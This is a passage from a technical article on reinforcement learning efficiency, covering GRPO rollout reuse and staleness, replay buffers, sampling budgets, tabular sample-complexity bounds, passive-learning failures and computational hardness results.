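Most of the research on this trade uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no value network. For each problem, the model generates a group of answers, often eight, and GRPO compares them with one another. As Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, define it, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

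If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update then makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

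The policy changes with every update, so GRPO keeps track of how far it has moved since it generated an answer. The importance ratio w of a token is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Each token contributes

min(w · A, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

to the objective, where clip replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest limit. Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.10 and now has 0.13. Its ratio is 1.3, so clipping removes its gradient, and this update does not push it up any further. The standard range suits fresh rollouts, whose ratios are close to 1.

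In a common set-up, the model generates enough rollouts for four updates, trains on each rollout once and then discards it. The reuse count is 1, and no rollout is more than three updates stale.

### How much of the time generation takes

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review of training methods, describes fresh rollouts as taking relatively little computation, because generating them requires only forward passes. The earlier count of operations supports this, since training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass. On that count, g is 1/3 and generation accounts for a quarter of the computation.

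When measured by time instead of arithmetic, g is much larger. Tian, Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which generation took around 80% of training time, and the blog post *RL Experience Replay* (2026) gives a similar figure. That makes g 4, twelve times the value from counting arithmetic. The difference arises mostly because tokens are generated in sequence. An 8,000-token answer takes about 8,000 forward passes, each of which has to wait for the one before, while training can process all the tokens together. A graphics processor does far fewer useful operations per second when it works one token at a time, even if it generates many answers side by side.

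Generation's share of the total time can be well below 80%. Tian, Xie and Wei timed standard GRPO on five models with four H200 processors. Dividing their generation times by their total times gives shares from 37% for Qwen3-Base-8B to 67% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If everything other than generation counts as training, g was between about 0.6 and 2.

Generation's share of training time rises when answers are longer. It also rises when their lengths vary widely, because processors that finish early wait for the longest answer in the batch. GRPO raises the share too, since it needs several answers per problem and has no value network to train. The share also depends on how the hardware is divided between generation and training. When Tian, Su and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on eight processors, idle time reached 60% of a training step under some divisions. The best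 division also changes during a run as the model's answers grow longer or shorter.

### How often to reuse a rollout

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues, 2026) works out how much reuse of rollouts is worthwhile when generating them takes a lot of computation. In its set-up, some processors generate rollouts and add them to a replay buffer, while others draw random training batches from the buffer without removing the rollouts. The derivation below follows *RL Experience Replay*.

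Each update trains on B rollouts from a buffer of N, and R new rollouts replace the R oldest. The reuse count is y = B/R. A rollout stays in the buffer for x = N/R updates, which is called the staleness horizon. If training on one rollout takes 1 unit of compute and generating one takes g, an update takes B + gR units.

Reuse makes updates cheaper but noisier. The theory bounds the noise in the gradient by an expression of the form

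v(x) · (1/B + 1/N + ρ/R)

Here v(x) is the noise in a single rollout's gradient, and this noise grows as the rollout gets older. The 1/B term reflects the small size of a batch, and the 1/N term reflects the limited variety in the buffer. The last term reflects correlation between rollouts, with strength ρ. Rollouts are correlated because training on earlier ones shapes the policy that generates later ones.

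With a small learning rate, the number of updates needed for given progress is proportional to this noise. Multiplying it by the cost of an update gives the total computation, up to a constant:

(B + gR) · v(x) · (1/B + 1/N + ρ/R) = v(x) · (y + g) · (1/y + 1/x + ρ)

For a fixed x, only the last two factors depend on y. Writing k for ρ + 1/x, their product is 1 + gk + ky + g/y. Its derivative with respect to y is k − g/y², which is zero at

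y* = √(g/k) = √(g/(ρ + 1/x))

The best reuse count therefore grows with the square root of the compute that generation takes, as σ* grew with the square root of δ in the earlier worked example. Reuse is worthwhile only if g is larger than ρ + 1/x, since otherwise y* is below 1.

Take g = 4 and ρ + 1/x = 0.25, which holds, for example, if rollouts stay in the buffer for eight updates and ρ is 0.125. Then y* = 4, and the model gives these relative costs:

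| Reuse count, y | Generation | Training | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 6.25 | – |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 28% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 36% |
| 8 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 28% |

With four uses per rollout, the model generates 60% fewer rollouts and trains on 60% more samples in total. Most of the saving comes from the second use. The saving depends heavily on g. Tian, Xie and Wei's timings give g values of 0.6 and 2, and with the same ρ and x, the savings are then only 4% and 22%.

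Even these figures are generous to replay, because every row assumes rollouts of the same age. A trainer that uses each rollout once can use it immediately, which makes v smaller. Lengthening the buffer has a cost and a benefit, since it raises v(x) but lowers 1/x. At the best reuse count, the best horizon is the one that minimises

v(x) · (1/√g + √(ρ + 1/x))²

so a team would have to measure how quickly old rollouts become noisy before it could choose a buffer size.

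Arnal and colleagues tested replay by training Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH problem set. With a well-chosen buffer, the model reached the same accuracy with up to about 40% less computation. One successful setting used five processors for generation and three for training, compared with six and two without replay, and took a third less processor time per update. If the six-and-two split kept all the processors fully busy, g was 3, and moving one processor from generation to training raised the reuse count to only 1.8.

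Replay slightly reduced progress per update, so the whole gain came from using less compute per update. Larger buffers slowed learning but also delayed the collapse that often ends such runs, and sometimes led to a higher peak. Replay also helped the model keep a variety of solutions. It improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, more than the accuracy of single answers.

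### Staleness without reuse

With a buffer, training uses rollouts more often and also later, so Arnal and colleagues' results do not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of age. Tian, Xie and Wei changed only the age. Their runs each made 4,096 updates on batches of 32 problems, with eight answers per problem, and used all of their roughly one million rollouts exactly once. Standard GRPO alternated between generation and training 1,024 times, and their method, μ-GRPO, did so four times. In each round, μ-GRPO generated a quarter of its rollouts and then made 1,024 updates on them, so the last update used rollouts that were 1,023 updates old.

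Switching less often between generation and training saves time even though the number of rollouts is the same. Each switch requires copying the new parameters from the training software to the generation software. Systems that switch often also keep the training data structures in the processor's memory during generation, so they can generate fewer answers at a time.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems. The middle column shows results for standard GRPO, with its usual clipping, run in the same four stages.

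| Model | Standard GRPO | Standard GRPO in four stages | μ-GRPO | Hours, standard | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

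On average, μ-GRPO was 1.53 times as fast, and it kept or improved accuracy on four of the five models. The largest speed-up, 2.2 times, was on Qwen3-Base-8B, the one model that lost accuracy. The average speed-up on the other four was 1.35 times. The accuracy gains of 0.2 and 0.3 points are too small to mean much, particularly because the team chose each run's best checkpoint using the same five benchmarks on which it reported accuracy. The results do show that very old rollouts need not ruin training.

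On programming problems, the method took 45.7 hours instead of 98.9 and reached 38.6% accuracy, compared with 39.3% for standard GRPO. In another test, generation and training ran at the same time on separate processors. Allowing rollouts up to 1,024 updates old cut the share of time the trainer spent waiting from 24% to under 1% and the total time from 22.3 hours to 17.4, with almost the same accuracy.

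Two more experiments, both on mathematics problems, measured what staleness costs. In one, the team generated a single fixed set of rollouts, eight for each problem, and went through it once with different batch sizes. Smaller batches mean more updates from the same rollouts, but the later updates use staler data:

| Problems per batch | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 157 | 41.9% |
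| 128 | 314 | 42.6% |
| 64 | 629 | 43.8% |
| 32 | 1,259 | 44.2% |

The extra updates helped more than the staler data hurt, and they required no extra arithmetic because every run processed the same rollouts once. However, the comparison may unfairly favor small batches. The main experiments used a single learning rate, and if this one did too, the large-batch runs took fewer steps without taking larger ones.

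The other experiment held the number of updates at 4,096 and varied the number of stages in which the model generated new rollouts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 45.7% with one stage, 46.1% with two, 48.0% with four and 47.3% with eight. The one-stage run took every rollout from the model as it was before these updates, yet scored less than two points below standard GRPO, which refreshed its rollouts 1,024 times. Going from one stage to four brought most of the benefit of fresh data, at least on this model.

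### Why very old rollouts can cause collapse

At a staleness of 1,024 updates, the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 removes the gradient from too many tokens, so learning levels off early. More tokens fall outside the range as the policy moves away from the one that generated the rollouts. When Tian, Xie and Wei widened the range to between 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

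They traced the collapse to wrong answers. Training lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong answer, and with a fixed set of rollouts, it keeps doing this to the same wrong answers from an old policy for hundreds of updates. In the runs that collapsed, the average importance ratio of tokens in wrong answers fell sharply, while in stable runs it stayed near 1.

Training still collapsed when the team removed the tokens with the smallest ratios from the update, though these had seemed the most likely cause. The removed tokens were those in wrong answers whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Training became stable when the team instead removed the tokens that came after the first such token, even though many of these later tokens had ordinary ratios.

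The reason is that GRPO weights each token by its own ratio alone. The model reaches a late token only after writing everything before it, so an exact correction would multiply that token's ratio by the ratios of all earlier tokens. If an early token's ratio is 0.0001 and all the others are 1, the current policy would produce this opening only one ten-thousandth as often as the old policy did, and the later tokens should get one ten-thousandth of the weight. GRPO trains on them at full weight because their own ratios are 1.

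μ-GRPO therefore uses the wide clipping range and drops a wrong answer entirely once any of its tokens crosses the threshold. This removes little data, between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model. Some upper limit on the ratio is still necessary, since removing it lowered accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.0% to 43.6%.

Other corrections can make old rollouts usable. Zheng, Zhao and Chen reported in October 2025 that M2PO lost no performance on rollouts at least 256 updates stale. In Tian, Xie and Wei's comparison, M2PO came close to standard GRPO's accuracy on all five models, including the one where μ-GRPO fell short, but saved little time on most of them. By contrast, *Sampler Replay* needed a correction on a number puzzle when rollouts were at most 63 updates old. How old rollouts can be depends on the update rule and the task.

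### Which rollouts to train on again

Rollouts can be used repeatedly as well as late. In an early example, *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) generated new rollouts for only part of each batch and filled the rest from a buffer of recent ones. Together with a method for choosing problems of suitable difficulty, this reduced training time by 23% to 62% at equal performance. Because that figure combines both methods, it does not show how much of the saving came from replay.

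Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, found that simple replay can fail. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-Base on mathematics problems. In their simple versions of replay, fresh and old rollouts went into one pool, from which the trainer drew whole groups of answers, either uniformly or with a preference for groups with mixed results. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent, over three training seeds:

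| Model size | No replay | Uniform replay | Replay favouring mixed groups | Yoo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| 4 billion | 27.8 | 26.9 | 26.0 | 29.4 |

Their own method keeps every fresh rollout in the batch and adds half as many old ones. It stores answers individually and is more likely to replay those with large advantages. If one of eight answers is correct, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so it tends to replay the rare success and leave out the common failures. It deletes rollouts after ten training steps.

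Its 1.7-point gain at 4 billion parameters is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds (2.3 points), so the evidence is stronger for the smaller gain at 1.7 billion. A single run at 8 billion, with smaller batches, showed no gain. In other single runs, drawing the whole batch from one pool reduced the 4-billion model's accuracy to well below that of training without replay, even when sampling still favored large advantages, so fresh rollouts seem important as an anchor for training.

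With this replay, the model learns more from each step, but each step takes more computation because the model generates as many new rollouts as before and the trainer has more to process. With equal computation for training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 points higher on average across four benchmarks with replay than without it, after seeing 86% as many problems. It had also generated fewer rollouts by then, a saving in computation that the comparison did not include.

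Raising the age limit from 10 to 60 steps reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3% in single runs. Compared with μ-GRPO, where rollouts were stale by a thousand updates, this suggests that repetition may harm training more than age does. But the two studies also differ in clipping, in how they handle wrong answers and in which rollouts they select, and any of these differences could explain the result. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gradually lowers a rollout's priority as it ages instead of setting a limit.

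*ReFlow* uses replay mainly to keep the trainer busy. When too few new rollouts have arrived, the trainer fills up to half the batch with rollouts it has already used, at half the usual weight, so replay determines at most a third of the update. The system keeps rollouts only from the two latest versions of the policy. Tian, Su and colleagues first tried replaying a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts, but this slowed learning and produced a worse model.

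With the limits in place, *ReFlow* processed 1.07 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as existing systems, on mathematics and on tasks with tools. The trainer's idle time fell from 56% to 16% for an 8-billion-parameter model. But throughput is a poor measure of learning because it counts replayed and new tokens equally. Better evidence is that *ReFlow* reached similar rewards in less time, although these were rewards on the training problems. Replay may not account for all of the gain, because the system also moves processors between generation and training within seconds as needs change, and better scheduling alone raised generation speed by 10% in one test.

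*ReFlow* uses each rollout at most twice on average, and Yoo and colleagues' method uses each one about 1.5 times. Value-based agents on simulated robots often use a sample several hundred times. A stored reward and next state remain correct for TD learning however old they are, whereas an old answer in GRPO only shows the results of an earlier policy's choices.

### Dividing a sampling budget

If reuse can remove only part of the cost of generation, it matters which rollouts a team generates in the first place. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 hours of H200 time on this question. They used each rollout once and measured the budget as

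C = P · n · M

where P is the number of problems per batch, n the number of answers per problem and M the number of updates. A budget of a million rollouts with 32 problems per batch pays for about 4,000 updates with 8 answers per problem, 500 updates with 64 answers, or 60 with 512.

The best group size n rose with the budget and then levelled off. Models trained with small groups improved quickly at first but then plateaued, and those trained with larger groups overtook them. On problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best n rose to 512, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further gain. Larger groups mean fewer updates per rollout, so the best split shifts from updates towards new samples as the budget grows, as it did for the value-based agents.

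Large groups did better, although in theory more updates with small groups would be better if the problems were independent. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, where an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. Even on the easier set, some problems that the model could sometimes solve at the start ended up with success rates near zero. Larger groups give a more reliable gradient for every problem in the batch, and fewer problems ended up this way for the same amount of computation.

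Hard problems are a second reason to use large groups. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 8 has a 15% chance of containing a correct answer, and a group of 128 has a 92% chance. A group without a correct answer provides no signal. Yet on problems with an initial success rate of at most about 6%, the best group size n was smaller than on the easier set, because very large groups use most of the budget on problems the model still cannot solve. Smaller groups allowed more updates on the problems it had begun to solve, which raised its average reward faster.

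The choice also depends on the goal. On the easier problems, larger groups mainly helped the model get all four attempts right, while on the hard ones they helped it get at least one right.

The number of problems per batch mattered less. On the easier set, changing it moved the final reward by about 2%, compared with 9% for changing n. Cheng and colleagues recommend using the fewest problems per batch that keep training stable, choosing n for the budget, and running as many updates as the remaining budget allows. They also raise the learning rate with the square root of the total batch size. The rise in n also appeared with two other models and two other algorithms, including PPO, but it stopped at different levels, so a team cannot apply this study's value of 512 elsewhere.

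### New answers to old problems

Teams also routinely reuse problems without reusing answers. The model generates a new group of answers each time it sees a problem, so none are stale. This reduces the number of problems needed, but not the amount of generation. Tian, Xie and Wei's runs, for example, went through their training set of about 40,000 problems just over three times.

Repetition can still save computation if it avoids problems that provide no learning signal. In Yoo and colleagues' runs, only 34% of answer groups from the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 49% from the 4-billion-parameter model contained both right and wrong answers, so at least half of rollouts had zero advantage. *Prompt replay* (2026) returns to problems of medium difficulty more often and generates new answers to them. Accuracy initially rose faster than the baseline's, but the baseline eventually caught up,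 so the method is more useful for short runs than long ones.

Generating new answers does not prevent a model from overfitting to its training problems. Cheng and colleagues compared training sets of 6,000 and 500 problems. With 6,000, performance on new problems kept improving up to 512 answers per problem. With 500, it was best at 256 answers per problem and got worse with more, even though every answer the model trained on was new.

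## What computation cannot extract from a fixed set of samples

With better algorithms, an agent can reuse the same problems or samples more times before reuse stops helping, but some limits hold for every algorithm. Random outcomes leave errors that no amount of computation can remove, and a buffer contains no data on actions the agent never tried. In some problems, the samples determine a good policy, but finding it would take far too long.

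### Random error and the minimum number of samples

The sharpest results on random error concern problems small enough for the agent to keep a table with one value for each action in each state. The agent also has a simulator that it can put into any state, so it doesn't have to find its way there. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that in the hardest problems of this kind, every algorithm needs on the order of

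S · A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

samples to estimate the optimal values. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, γ the discount factor, and ε the largest error allowed anywhere in the table. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). This upper limit is also called the effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The full bound includes a constant and a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the table and the required certainty.

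With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula gives 20 million samples. Values can reach 100, so the allowed error is 1% of the range. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is also 1% of the range, it gives 2 million.

The third power of the effective horizon h comes from how errors build up. The value of the next state can vary by as much as h, so an average over n samples per state-action pair may be off by about h/√n. A loose bound adds these errors over h steps to get h²/√n, and keeping that below ε would take h⁴/ε² samples per pair. Azar and colleagues found a tighter bound by considering the variance of the total reward. The total lies between 0 and h, so its variance is at most h², and this variance is a discounted sum of the variances from individual steps. Each of the h steps therefore contributes about h on average, which makes the typical error per step √h/√n. These errors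 add up to h^1.5/√n, so n has to be about h³/ε².

Their hard problems contain states that usually lead back to themselves. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, then keeps the agent in the same state with probability p and otherwise ends the rewards for good. Its value is 1/(1 − γp), or about 50 when p and γ are both 0.99. Estimating p from n samples then gives a value with a standard error of about 249/√n, so reaching a standard error of 1 takes roughly 62,000 samples of this one action, or 62 million if p and γ are both 0.999. The only information about p in the samples is the fraction of times the agent stayed, and more computation cannot make that fraction a more accurate estimate of p.

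### Planning on estimated probabilities

A simple method reaches the minimum. The agent samples every action in every state equally often and records the frequency P̂ with which each next state follows. It then treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and repeatedly recalculates the whole table:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the theorem of Azar and colleagues requires 637 sweeps through the table. Each sweep uses all the samples, so this is similar to reusing each sample 637 times.

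Accurate values do not guarantee an equally good policy, because a small error can make the agent choose a slightly worse action at every step. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) proves that the same minimum number of samples is still enough to find a policy within ε of the best. Any planning method works if it solves the estimated model accurately. Stopping the planner early is risky because the bound multiplies its remaining error by 9/(1 − γ), which is 900 at γ = 0.99.

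The estimated probabilities can be poor. With 100,000 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula requires about 1,000 samples of each action in each state, although 100,000 next states may be possible. Most of the frequencies are then zero or very rough, but planning with them still gives a good policy.

This does not take enormous computation either. Repeated sweeps take about as long as reading the samples, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and a logarithmic factor. Agarwal and colleagues cite a faster solver whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of samples.

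These guarantees still required at least 1/(1 − γ)² samples per state-action pair, or 10,000 at γ = 0.99, even when only a rough policy was needed. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lowered the threshold to about 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the guarantees now cover every sample size at which an algorithm can do better than guessing. One of the paper's two methods adds small random amounts to the rewards to separate policies that would otherwise be almost tied.

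### What a single pass loses

Q-learning does not estimate the transition probabilities. In the version theorists usually analyse, the agent draws one next state for every state-action pair, moves each value a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and discards the samples. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that this version needs on the order of S · A/((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²) samples. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) is 100 at γ = 0.99. They also constructed a problem with only four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs this extra factor of samples under either of two standard learning-rate schedules.

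The cause is again the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. With only one action, there is nothing to maximise, and the same one-pass method reaches the minimum.

Replanning on stored samples can therefore save up to a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) in the worst case. *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (Wainwright, 2019) also removes this factor, by making each update less noisy. At the start of each round, the algorithm freezes a copy of the table and uses a large set of samples to estimate the copy's average target accurately. For each update that follows, it calculates one target from the current table and one from the copy, using the same new sample, and adds their difference to the accurate average.

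Suppose the next state is equally likely to be either of two states, whose values are 40 and 60 in the copy and 41 and 61 in the current table. If we ignore the reward and discounting, an ordinary target is either 41 or 61, depending on which state comes next. The new target adds the difference between the two tables, which is 1 for both states, to the copy's average of 50, so it is always 51. The noise cancels because both tables are evaluated at the same next state. Each update takes about twice as much arithmetic as an ordinary one, which is far less than hundreds of sweeps would take.

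Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case requirements compare as follows:

| Method | Samples per state-action pair | With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any algorithm | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 million |
| Planning on estimated probabilities | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 million |
| One-pass Q-learning | 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100 million |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 million |

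Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that planning on an estimated model is also optimal in two harder settings, one where the agent has to explore for itself and one where it has only a fixed set of records. This approach takes more memory and computation than model-free methods. It is not yet known whether model-free methods can match it in every case while still using less memory.

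The formula is little help in calculating how much data a robot needs, because it assumes that nothing learned in one state carries over to another, whereas a network generalises across states. Even a 10 × 10 black-and-white image has 2^100 possible states, which would make the bound enormous. The bound also describes the worst case. If rewards and next states are deterministic, one sample of each state-action pair determines the whole table. The fitted D_min of the earlier scaling laws is not an estimate of this minimum.

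The factor of 1/(1 − γ) does not predict the savings for deep networks either. SAC with one update per step and a batch size of 256 already uses each sample about 256 times, far more than a one-pass method. How many samples it saves with more updates per step depends on how well its networks learn, which the tabular theorems do not cover.

### Actions that the samples do not cover

The theorems above assume samples of every action in every state. But an agent that has to collect its samples by acting in an environment gets them only for the actions it tries in the states it reaches.

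An agent faces a combination lock with 20 stages and two buttons. At each stage, one button leads to the next stage and the other ends the attempt. Only opening the lock earns a reward. If the agent presses buttons at random, it opens the lock about once in a million (2^20) attempts.

Suppose the agent stores 10,000 random attempts, or about 20,000 steps. There is a 99% chance that no attempt opened the lock. If the best attempt passed 13 stages and failed at the 14th, the agent can work out the first 14 buttons, but all 2^6 = 64 combinations of the other six fit the data equally well. Every stored reward is zero, so a value network that predicts zero everywhere has no TD error, and a million further updates would leave it unchanged.

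An agent that plans its attempts can open the lock in at most 230 steps. It repeats the buttons it knows are right, then tries a button at the next stage. If the attempt ends, the other button was right. With a simulator that can start at any stage, 20 samples are enough. The 20,000 random steps failed because almost all of them repeated the first few stages.

Random behaviour tries a range of actions, but a skilled agent mostly repeats the ones it prefers, so its records can be a poor basis for training another agent. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested this with pairs of DQN agents. In each pair, the active agent played an Atari game and learned from its replay buffer as usual. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order but never chose an action during training. The two agents otherwise differed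 only in their random initial parameters.

The passive agents generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games. Both had received the same number of samples and made the same number of updates, so neither can explain the difference.

A small error in estimated value can make the passive agent choose badly. Suppose the true values of three actions in some state are 10, 9 and 7, and the active agent almost always takes the first. The passive agent learns the 10 accurately, but it has few samples of the third action and generalises its value to 11, so it chooses that action every time. An active agent would soon correct the same error by trying the action. The passive agent doesn't learn from its own actions, so the error remains and may lead it into states its data doesn't cover, where its estimates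 are even worse.

Several further experiments support this explanation:

- When the passive agent made more updates on the same data, it did worse.
- When the active agent's networks supplied the targets, the passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but most of the gap in performance remained. TD learning's reliance on its own estimates therefore amplifies the problem without being its main cause.
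- When the active agent acted more randomly, the passive agent came closer to it.
- When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially. With half, it disappeared.

In another version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on those games. The copy's performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, although it started with a good policy and trained on data from that same policy. It also collapsed when it learned from actual returns, with no value estimates in its targets. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that a flexible network trained long enough on almost any fixed data will exploit the gaps in it.

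The agents that Li, Kumar and colleagues trained on fish-swim were passive too, so the lack of feedback may have caused some of the harm at high update-to-data ratios. An agent that collects its own data might tolerate more updates.

The conclusion about almost any fixed data is too strong for very large or varied datasets. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their buffer of 1 million samples with earlier work in which agents learned well from the full 200 million, and Reanalyse also learned successfully from DQN's records. The conclusion also does not carry over directly to language models, because μ-GRPO lost less than two points when it trained on a single set of rollouts.

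### How much fresh interaction is enough

A learned model does not remove the need for feedback. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with DreamerV3 on 31 tasks in simulated control and simple games. Passive agents again fell short on many tasks, even when they had the active agent's complete buffer from the start. In a small maze, the active agent's final path went through places it had visited a median of 650 times during training, while the path of a passive agent trained on the complete buffer went through places with a median of 54.5 visits. The passive agent's policy had learned to exploit errors in the model, which led it into less-visited parts of the maze.

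Both parts of the agent contributed to the failure. When the passive agent used the active agent's model, it still did worse than the active agent, though only slightly on some tasks. Training on just the second half of the buffer, which contains the more skilled behaviour, made performance worse because that half covers fewer states.

Adding 10% self-generated data brought the passive agents back to about the active agent's level. A more selective method reached similar performance with an average of 5.67%. Every 5,000 steps, it tested the policy for four episodes and compared the model's error on those episodes with its error on stored data. If the ratio was above 1.35, the agent collected 2,000 new samples.

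The 5.67% excludes the test episodes. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, running four every 5,000 steps adds 800,000 steps to a million-step run. Chen, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs these tests and suggest running them less often. But with tests as frequent as they were in the experiments, the fixed 10% schedule is better evidence that a little fresh interaction can help a lot.

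The original data can also provide good coverage. When the active agent collected samples to improve its model instead of to earn rewards, passive agents trained on them generally did better than the active agent. On two hard tasks, however, these samples worked much worse than those collected to earn rewards, because too few were relevant to the task. On one of these tasks, quadruped-run, combining the two goals could work better than using the task reward alone. A team that records demonstrations for a robot would therefore benefit from recording some exploration too.

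### Problems where the calculation takes too long

Even when a few samples are enough to determine a good policy, an agent still has to compute it. For some problems, theorists have shown that this is very probably impossible in a reasonable time, meaning polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which the optimal value is a weighted sum of d known features of the state, with unknown weights. An agent can learn a good policy from a number of samples polynomial in d, regardless of the number of states. But unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do so in general, even with two actions and no randomness in the next state. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose solutions are easy to check, and RP contains problems that a randomised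 algorithm can solve quickly. Most researchers believe that the two differ, but nobody has proved it.

The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into an environment. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values for v variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Each state is one complete assignment of values. The agent sees a clause that the assignment violates and picks one of its three variables to flip. At least one of the three must be wrong, so some action always brings the agent closer to the solution. A version with two actions splits this choice into two steps.

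The agent earns a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of time, it receives a reward of 1 with a tiny probability that depends on its distance from the solution, so a fast algorithm will almost certainly receive only zeros when time runs out. The distance is a simple sum over the variables, so the rewards can be chosen to make the optimal values weighted sums of known features, with the solution hidden in the weights. An agent that always learned a good policy quickly would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, even though 100 variables have about 10^30 possible assignments.

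This result depends on the noise in the reward. If the agent always received the tiny average reward instead of an occasional 1, it could calculate its distance to the solution from that reward. With deterministic rewards, an earlier algorithm solves such problems in time proportional to d times the length of an episode.

The theorem limits the trade between computation and samples in both directions. A few samples suffice in principle, but they don't help an agent that cannot process them in time. Collecting more samples to save computation doesn't work either, because each sample takes time to collect and the theorem applies to every algorithm whose total running time is polynomial.

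A stronger limit follows from a stronger assumption, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, even with random choices. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) shows that, if this holds, the running time with three actions must grow at least roughly as the exponential of d^(1/4) or H^(1/4), whichever is smaller, where H is the length of an episode. The paper's own algorithms take about the exponential of d or √H, again whichever is smaller, so the exact running time required is still unknown.

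### Exploration and prediction

Puzzles of this kind may seem irrelevant to deep learning, because training a neural network is also intractable in the worst case and yet usually works. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore asked whether reinforcement learning would still be hard if prediction were easy.

Some environments have a small number of hidden states, each of which can produce many different observations. For example, a robot might be in one of five rooms and see a different camera image every time it enters one. Each image comes from only one room, but the agent doesn't know the rule that links images to rooms. The number of episodes it needs depends on the number of rooms and only on the logarithm of the number of possible rules. For general sets of rules, the running time of known algorithms grows with the number of rules itself.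 When the rules are neural networks, that number is exponential in the number of neurons.

Golowich and colleagues constructed families of such environments in which learning to reach every hidden state takes far more computation than learning to predict labels from observations. They can make the gap larger than any fixed power of the problem's size. They also showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, a reward-seeking agent cannot in general learn efficiently even with access to a perfect solver for the prediction problem.

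The gap between exploration and prediction depends on a problem called learning parities with noise. A solver sees random bit strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. If all the labels are right, the solver can find the positions by solving a system of linear equations. If a fraction 1/2 − δ of the labels are wrong, the number of samples needed to determine the positions grows only as about 1/δ², but Golowich and colleagues assume that the computing time needed to find them grows faster than any power of 1/δ.

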